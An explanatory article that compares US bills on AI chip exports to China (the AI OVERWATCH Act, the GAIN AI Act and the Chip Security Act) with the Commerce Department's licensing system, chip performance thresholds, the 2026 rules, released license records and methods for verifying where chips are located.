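# Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act compared with the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act

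## How the Commerce Department licenses AI chip exports

Brian Mast, a Republican from Florida, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. His AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it licenses powerful AI chips for sale to China and other adversaries, and give Congress a chance to block the sale. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of buyers in those countries, and the Chip Security Act would add technical checks of where exported chips are running. All three build on a licensing system that Congress created in 2018, which gives the executive branch broad discretion.

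### The 2018 law and the path of a license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense* (2021), the president "shall control" exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Section 4813 gives the daily work to the Secretary of Commerce, who must keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them as appropriate. A license is the government's permission for a particular export. The Secretary can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it.

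The aims Congress set out in section 4811 give officials little guidance on chips. They include preserving American military superiority and keeping American companies competitive in global markets, and the section allows controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the economy. Officials must further all of these aims at once, and Congress did not rank them, so both supporters and opponents of selling a given chip to China can cite the section.

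The most important entry for AI chips on the Commerce Control List, the list of controlled items, is 3A090. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the entries, with other departments taking part under section 4814. BIS introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls under 3A090 when its performance crosses certain thresholds, so BIS does not have to add it by name. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a classification. Section 4821 exempts these regulations from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments, so BIS can tighten or loosen a control with immediate effect. The president must give the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees advance notice of a proposed amendment and an explanation of it.

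Section 4815 calls for a licensing procedure that involves other agencies, and BIS sets out the steps in the part of its regulations titled *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. Within nine days of registering an exporter's application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must cite legal grounds for a denial. A department that doesn't respond in that time counts as having no objection.

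If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which BIS describes on its page *Operating Committee (OC)* as the first step in resolving license disputes. The chair weighs the departments' recommendations and decides alone. In section 4822 Congress allowed majority votes on a few subjects, among them jet engine technology, commercial communication satellites and "emerging or foundational technology", but it did not name advanced chips. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and the appeal must come from an official in a Senate-confirmed post. That committee decides by majority vote. The head of a dissenting department can then appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes, and finally to the president. The process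 should take no more than 90 days, though several steps pause the count, such as a check on the buyer before licensing.

The Pentagon can therefore take a disputed chip sale to the president, but it cannot appeal if the president approves the sale.

Congress has almost no role in this process. Under section 4813(c), the Secretaries of State and Commerce must notify three committees at least 30 days before licensing militarily significant goods for a government that has repeatedly supported terrorism. The regulation names Iran, North Korea and Syria but not China, and even for the named countries ECRA provides for notice but not a vote. For other licenses, members have to ask. Section 4820(h) lets the chairman or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction obtain any license application. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee finds that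 withholding it is contrary to the national interest, a restriction that bears on Mast's release of license records. Congress also receives yearly reports, but they arrive after the chips have shipped. The Commerce Secretary's report is due by December 31 under section 4824, and in August 2025 Congress added a report on license applications involving blacklisted companies in arms-embargoed countries.

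### How the rules measure a chip

Control number 3A090 rests on two numbers. Total processing performance measures computing power:

*Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation*

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is the reason for the formula's factor of 2. In practice, the score is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 8,000.

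*Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters*

The applicable area includes logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) with modern, non-planar transistors, but not memory stacks. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from getting around a limit on single chips by wiring together many small, efficient ones.

The stricter half of the entry, 3A090.a, covers data-center chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The milder half, 3A090.b, covers chips that score at least 2,400 but below 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

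NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rules count performance without sparsity, which SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, gives as 1,979 trillion. Someone who mistakenly used the higher figure would give the H200 a score of 31,664, which fails the test BIS adopted in January 2026 for sales to China.

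| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | Total processing performance | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | about 8 |

Some of these inputs are less certain than others. The H20's speed and bandwidth come from a reseller's listings, which Tom's Hardware reproduced in *New Nvidia AI GPUs Designed to Get Around US Export Bans*. Nvidia gives 814 square millimeters as the area of the Hopper die, the design used in both the H20 and the H200. *Nvidia DC Chips Comparison*, by the-dsvolk, lists 4,500 for the B200 under the label "sparse", but Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip B200 server imply about 9,000 per chip with sparsity and about 4,500 without. The B200's area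 is an estimate based on Nvidia's description of two dies, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print.

The H20 falls 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and slightly below the 3.2 density threshold. Nvidia deliberately designed it that way for China after the 2023 rule, cutting computing power but keeping memory bandwidth, which 3A090 does not limit for processors. SemiAnalysis, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, expected the H20 to run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. This is possible because producing text from a trained model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory.

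### The H20 and H200 decisions

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, as the company disclosed to investors the following week. Section 4813(a)(15) lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company by individual notice, so it did not have to amend 3A090. The notice covered chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. That arrangement seems to conflict with section 4815(c), which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

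The H200 has between six and seven times the H20's computing power by the measure in the table. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the U.S. government. Less than two weeks later, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) that House Republicans were calling for chip exports to be overseen like arms sales.

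BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) moved applications to export some chips to end users in China and Macau from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits. Officials can still deny an application for a chip that qualifies.

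Several of the conditions concern American supply. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. For each chip model, the computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. The American total includes every sale since the model's commercial launch, which makes the cap looser than it sounds.

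The chips also may not go to military or intelligence users, and the exporter must report how the buyer will screen customers who rent the chips remotely and how it will physically secure the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China to qualify. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from anywhere else.

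### The November 2026 rule and what is in force now

These rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not buy the same chips.

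BIS narrowed that opening on November 19, 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open for comment afterwards. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, added up across linked data centers. By the figures in the table, that is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license. The requirement does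 not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to buyers whom the rules exclude. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that it had never enforced. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ECRA assigns this work to the Secretary of Commerce in consultation with State, Defense and Energy,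 and with other agencies "as appropriate", so the arrangement may well be lawful, but it suggests that the statute does little to settle who actually decides.

As of early December 2026, the 3A090 thresholds still determine which chips need a license, and the November rule governs remote access and the five added countries. Neither BIS's summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions a change to the January policy, so case-by-case review probably still applies to direct sales of H200-class chips to China.

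### What the current rules leave open

Congress does not vote on these licenses. ECRA does not provide for a vote, and neither of the 2026 rules could have created one. Members who object to a sale can demand the licensing documents or try to pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role before a license is issued.

The GAIN AI Act responds to a complaint that American buyers have no priority, which was closer to the truth in 2025 than it is now. The January rule puts American orders first on paper, but only for the less powerful chips that qualify for case-by-case review, and only against buyers in China and Macau. It relies on the exporter's own certification, and BIS could drop the condition as quickly as it adopted it. ECRA itself protects a narrower group, which doesn't include start-ups or universities waiting for chips. Under section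 4815(d), officials must refuse a license that would significantly harm the defense industrial base, for example by reducing the supply of American-made goods that the Pentagon or another agency is likely to buy.

Section 4820(a)(7) allows the Secretary to conduct "post-shipment verifications", in which officials check on goods after delivery, but does not require them. The January rule's laboratory test takes place before a chip leaves the United States, and the November rule's customer checks cover who owns and uses a data center. BIS can require a location check in an individual license, but no general rule requires one, and smugglers have exploited that. The Chip Security Act would make such checks a standing requirement.

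## The AI OVERWATCH Act: notice to Congress before each license

Mast introduced H.R. 6875 on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. Six other Republicans joined him, including the chairs of the House Intelligence Committee and the House select committee on China. The bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would add a section to ECRA on "covered integrated circuits" (covered chips), which are data-center chips whose sale to an adversary would need both a license and notice to Congress.

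### One application under H.R. 6875

By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). ECRA did not require BIS to tell Congress first, but Mast's bill would have.

Nvidia would still have applied to BIS. Because Tencent has its headquarters in China, the statute would require a license for the sale, and BIS could not drop that requirement by changing its own rules. A Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would need one too, because the bill also covers buyers whose ultimate parent is in a country of concern. Those countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The bill would also bar BIS from issuing general licenses, which approve a whole class of exports. Otherwise, one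 general license could cover every H200 sale to China and leave Congress no individual cases to review.

At least 30 days before approving a chip sale, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the number of chips, the end user and the license conditions. It would also have to make several certifications, each of which looks difficult to make for a sale to Tencent.

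BIS would have to certify that enforceable mechanisms ensure Tencent "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. Because the wording covers past conduct, a promise of future good conduct would not be enough. BIS would also have to explain how the license conditions address "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and any law that obliges companies to help the security services. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

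The supply certification is strict. BIS would have to certify that the sale does not reduce the availability of covered chips to Americans, and that the supply of major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, can meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers. An official could hardly certify the second point honestly if any American company were still waiting for memory.

BIS would also certify that the sale does not harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power. If all 75,000 chips were H200s, they would add about 1.2 billion in total processing performance to China's stock, roughly a hundred times the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold for a data center. Read literally, the certification requirement rules out almost any sale of that size. BIS might argue that the American chips would only replace Chinese ones Tencent would otherwise buy, but the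 bill does not settle whether that would justify certification.

The package would include the analysis behind the certifications, an assessment of the sale's effect on American leadership in AI, and any separate view from the Director of National Intelligence. BIS would then wait 30 days, after which it could issue the license unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution of disapproval.

### Cancellation, the freeze and trusted companies

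H.R. 6875 would cancel every existing license for covered chips going to buyers from countries of concern on the day it became law. BIS would then have to deny every new application until 14 days after Congress received a national security strategy on chip exports, so the notices to Congress would not begin immediately.

The Commerce Secretary would write the strategy with other departments. It would include an intelligence assessment of China's chip production and a finding on whether China would slow its own chip program if its companies could buy American chips. Much of the case for selling to China depends on that question, because advocates argue that access keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

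The bill sets no deadline for finishing the strategy, so an administration that opposed exports could keep the freeze in place indefinitely by never doing so. An administration that favored exports could end the freeze with a strategy that had little detail, because Congress does not have to approve it.

The bill would also loosen current rules by letting a "trusted United States person", in practice probably a large American cloud company, send covered chips to its own data centers abroad without a license. The chips would have to stay out of countries of concern and remain under the company's ownership and control. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. It would also have to meet security standards, including standards for remote access,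 and pass yearly audits or attest that it complies. BIS would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

### How the text changed in 2026

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a companion bill on April 30, 2026 with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, two from each party. That bill, S. 4456, is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In June, Mast offered a third version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment closely follows the Senate text, except on disapproval by Congress.

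| | H.R. 6875 (December 2025) | S. 4456 (April 2026) | Mast's amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips barred outright | None after the freeze | Restricted chips | Restricted chips |
| Supply certification | No harm to American buyers; enough components for all American demand | No harm to the defense industrial base, including chip and component availability | Same as S. 4456 |
| Wait before a license | 30 days | 30 days; 60 for notices sent July 10 to September 7 | Same as S. 4456 |
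| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes, with fast-track procedures | No | Yes, without fast-track procedures |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled | Canceled |
| Freeze on new licenses | Until 14 days after the strategy | Same | Same |
| Earliest change to chip thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

The supply certification became easier to sign because officials would no longer have to find that there are enough components for every American buyer. They would only have to find that the sale does no harm to the defense industrial base, which the text defines to include the availability of chips. The military certification became harder to sign because BIS would have to state that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports, has supported or will support the Chinese military or security services.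 Such a statement seems close to impossible for a company on the Pentagon's list.

The largest change is the ban on restricted chips. BIS would have to deny every license for a chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, or with at least 1,600 and a performance density of 21 or more. The chips tabulated earlier fall on different sides of these lines:

- The H20 is a covered chip only because of its memory bandwidth. It narrowly misses the bill's limits on computing power and density, as it does those of 3A090. But the bill also covers any data-center chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has about 4,000. It is not restricted.
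- The H200, at 15,832, is well above the main threshold for covered chips (4,800) and a quarter below the restricted line. On density it is closer, at 19.4 against 21. BIS could still license it, with notice to Congress.
- The B200 is restricted. Its area is an estimate, so its density of about 22 is uncertain, but its score of 36,000 is enough.

Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 face a much lower limit. They are restricted if they score at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A new chip with the H200's specifications would therefore be illegal to sell to China, while the H200 itself would not. The lower limit is probably meant to stop Nvidia from designing new chips that score just under 21,000, as it designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 limits.

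However, this lower limit does not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could still seek licenses for a new chip with the H20's modest computing power and even faster memory.

BIS could change any of these thresholds only after the waiting period in the table and with a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The committee's chair could not approve a change alone. Under the 2026 texts, BIS would also have to consult Congress 30 days ahead and find that the change does not harm national security.

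### The arms-sale model

Mast took the disapproval procedure from the one for arms sales. Since the 1970s, presidents have had to notify Congress of large weapons sales, usually 30 days before going ahead, and Congress can object. H.R. 6875 applies the Senate rules in section 601(b) of a 1976 arms export law. If a committee has not acted on a resolution after ten days, a supporter can move to take it to the floor, where debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster. The House procedure is weaker because a resolution gets priority only after a committee reports it, so a chair who favored a sale could leave the resolution in committee.

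At first, the two chambers could block an arms sale without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended that in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about the House's attempt to order a deportation by overruling the attorney general. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress switched to joint resolutions for arms sales in 1986. Since a president who wants a sale will probably veto the resolution, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to stop the sale.

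Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against missiles for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him 66 days after the administration announced the sales.

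On paper, Congress could pass a resolution and override a veto within 30 days, though nothing in the record suggests it would move that fast. The Senate could take up the resolution after ten days, and the House could pass it the same week. The president could then hold it for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it, which would leave a few days for two override votes.

The deadline matters less than it seems, because a joint resolution is a law. If Congress enacted one on day 45, it could still revoke the license and stop any chips that had not shipped. But Congress can already pass such a law without Mast's bill. H.R. 6875 adds early notice and a way to force a vote in the Senate. Mast's June amendment drops the Senate provision, so its disapproval clause gives Congress little power that it does not already have. The clause also limits what a resolution may reveal from the license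 file to the quantity and type of chips and the identity of the buyer.

Congress can influence an arms sale even when a vote to block it fails. Before the 1986 override vote, Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win over senators. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees also hold up arms sales informally before the official notice, though no statute requires this. The 30-day notice in H.R. 6875 might encourage a similar custom for chips, but the bill would not create one.

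H.R. 5022, an earlier House bill, would instead block each shipment unless Congress approved it, so the president would need a majority in both chambers for every sale. *Chadha* does not rule this out, because an approval is also an ordinary law.

### What binds without a vote

The stronger parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act would take effect on enactment and do not depend on a resolution: the cancellation of licenses, the freeze, the ban on general licenses and, in the 2026 versions, the ban on restricted chips. This may be why S. 4456 can do without a disapproval procedure. Congress would decide in advance that the best chips may not go to China, so it would not have to find a two-thirds majority each time.

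The certifications also bind BIS, but they are easier to evade than the 21,000 line, which leaves officials much less room for judgment. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under ECRA from the general law on court review of agency actions, and the new provisions would sit in the same part of ECRA. A competitor or advocacy group that thought a certification was false would probably struggle to get a judge to examine it. Officials who answer to the president would be certifying a sale that the president may want, and the main check on them would be the two committees that receive the file.

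### The dispute of January 2026

The bill's loudest critics were allies of the president. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, campaigned against it on social media. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming that the bill came from Republican opponents of Trump and former Obama and Biden staff who wanted to weaken the president's authority. Mast replied that people who stood to profit from the chip sales were funding the campaign, and he continued to compare those sales to arms sales, which Congress already reviews. His committee approved the bill on January 21 with support from nearly all members of both parties.

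The complaint about presidential authority is legally weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS can license chips only because Congress delegated that power in ECRA. A better, practical objection is that a freeze with no end date and certifications that officials can't honestly sign would amount to a ban, even though Mast presents the bill as oversight. That may well be right for H200-class chips, at least under the December text.

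Nvidia has long argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chipmakers. But in 2026, after Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing had blocked the purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. If Lutnick was right, China was pursuing independence even when American chips were on offer, and selling it more of them would not necessarily have kept it dependent.

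### The license records of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Mast released BIS records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026.

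The legal basis for publishing the documents was section 1761(h)(2)(B) of ECRA, which is section 4820(h)(2)(B) in the U.S. Code. Under that provision, the full committee decides whether to publish, though the press release credits Mast's own authority. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that members voted that day to make the documents public.

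Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD through a subsidiary. ByteDance got the same split, EconoTimes reported. The Decoder had described a limit of 75,000 H200s per buyer, so the limit seems to have applied to each seller separately. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr.

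Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected were smuggling fronts. He did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. According to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Under H.R. 6875, members could have questioned that rating before BIS approved anything.

The Commerce Department replied that it had followed the January 2026 rule, including its added security conditions. BIS said several agencies take part in such decisions. Nvidia called the approved volumes limited and said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which hardly suggested automatic approval.

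The records contain little information about how many chips arrived. BIS marked the approvals "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chips in China. China therefore received some chips, but probably far fewer than the 879,000 that BIS approved. The bill would cancel the unused part of those licenses.

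## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act would make BIS require some way of checking on AI chips after they leave the United States. The notices and certifications in the AI OVERWATCH Act would do little to stop a lawful buyer from secretly sending chips on to China, because smugglers don't apply for licenses. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), joined by three other Republicans and four Democrats.

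### Evidence of smuggling

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered China in three months.

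Prosecutors have brought several large cases. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement in December 2025, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Days later, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 apiece, roughly the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items were probably servers containing thousands of chips.

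Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### From a tracker on every chip to a choice of checks

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that covered products have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported. It covered chips classified under 3A090, computers containing them and some related items. The requirement would have applied whatever the destination, because a chip sold lawfully in one country can be moved to another.

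Companies authorized to export these products would have had to report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtained credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce and Defense departments would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off remotely. BIS would then have had two years to require any mechanisms the Secretary found appropriate.

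The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) changed the bill's wording from "outfitted with" to "secured by". Under the new wording, a chip could be secured by an inspection of the building that houses it, without anything on the chip itself. In March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

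| | As introduced (May 2025) | House redraft (July 2025) | Huizenga's amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS must require | A location mechanism on the product | Location verification by one of several means | A reliable check for illegal diversion to an embargoed or other designated country, by one of several means |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
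| Reports to BIS | License holders must report suspected diversion | Same | BIS may require reports when a check fails |
| Chips not meant for data centers | Covered if the listed export categories include them | No mechanism required | No mechanism required |
| Further study | Added mechanisms, including altered functionality | Improvements to the chosen mechanisms | Same, yearly from the second year |
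| Waiver | None | Only after BIS extends its controls to competing foreign chips | If the checks burden American competitiveness and meet two other tests |

The U.S. House's June text lists three kinds of check and lets BIS add others. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. The second is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company or another firm that BIS considers reliable. The third is "ping-based" verification, which measures how quickly a chip responds to a message. Faisal's summary of the measure now headed for the defense bill, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", is consistent with this list.

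BIS could choose different checks for different regions and companies. It could probably let a large American cloud company sign statements about its own data centers, while requiring a little-known buyer in a country with a smuggling problem to answer pings. A distributor that resells chips could not use the statements, because the signer must keep continuous control of the chips.

### Timing a reply

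Ping-based verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back, and the server records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, since the number is new each time, and the signature shows which chip replied. The delay then sets a maximum distance:

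*Distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the distance is calculated from half the response time. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

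Some links are faster than ordinary fiber, so the strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The radius then grows to 1,200 km, which still rules out mainland China but not Malaysia or most of Sumatra. Servers in several cities would narrow the area, because the chip has to lie inside all of their circles.

The method gets harder to use closer to China. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so at the strict limit, even a server in the same city would need to receive the chip's reply in under 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

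A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy processor can also add delay. The check also depends on a secret key, trustworthy servers and a working connection. A chip that stops responding may be in China or may just be broken.

Bamba Gueye and colleagues tested the underlying idea on ordinary internet computers in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), long before anyone proposed it for AI chips. They timed signals between machines at known positions, treated each machine in turn as the unknown one, and estimated its position from the overlap of the circles. Their median error was under 100 km in the United States and under 25 km in Western Europe. They calibrated the signal speed for each server, which gives a tighter estimate than using the physical limit but a weaker guarantee, and no one had a reason to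 fake a machine's location. For chips, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to identify the country in most places.

### Satellites, inspectors and inventories

Satellite positioning can locate a receiver to within meters, but the signals barely reach the inside of a data center, and AI chips have no receivers. Adding them would mean new hardware, which Huizenga's amendment does not require. A receiver also reports only its own position, so it can't establish where the chip is if someone can separate the two.

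An inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and see whether they are installed. This is stronger evidence than any ping, but only for the day of the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits. Owners who know when an inspector is coming can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice. The text doesn't prevent surprise visits, so BIS could provide for them in its rules.

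Inventory software runs all the time and can detect within hours that a chip has stopped reporting. It shows that the same chips are still connected to the same system. Used alone, it relies on what the owner's machines report and can't determine where the chips are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a free tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers inventory and monitor their chips across several data centers. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

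On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites in person. Nvidia had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

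Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia sells millions a year, so most of its chips are still outside the system, and Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date for the new requirement. The requirement is also only a company policy, which Nvidia could drop, and it does not bind AMD's customers or foreign buyers that aren't cloud companies. The Chip Security Act would apply to all of them, with penalties under ECRA.

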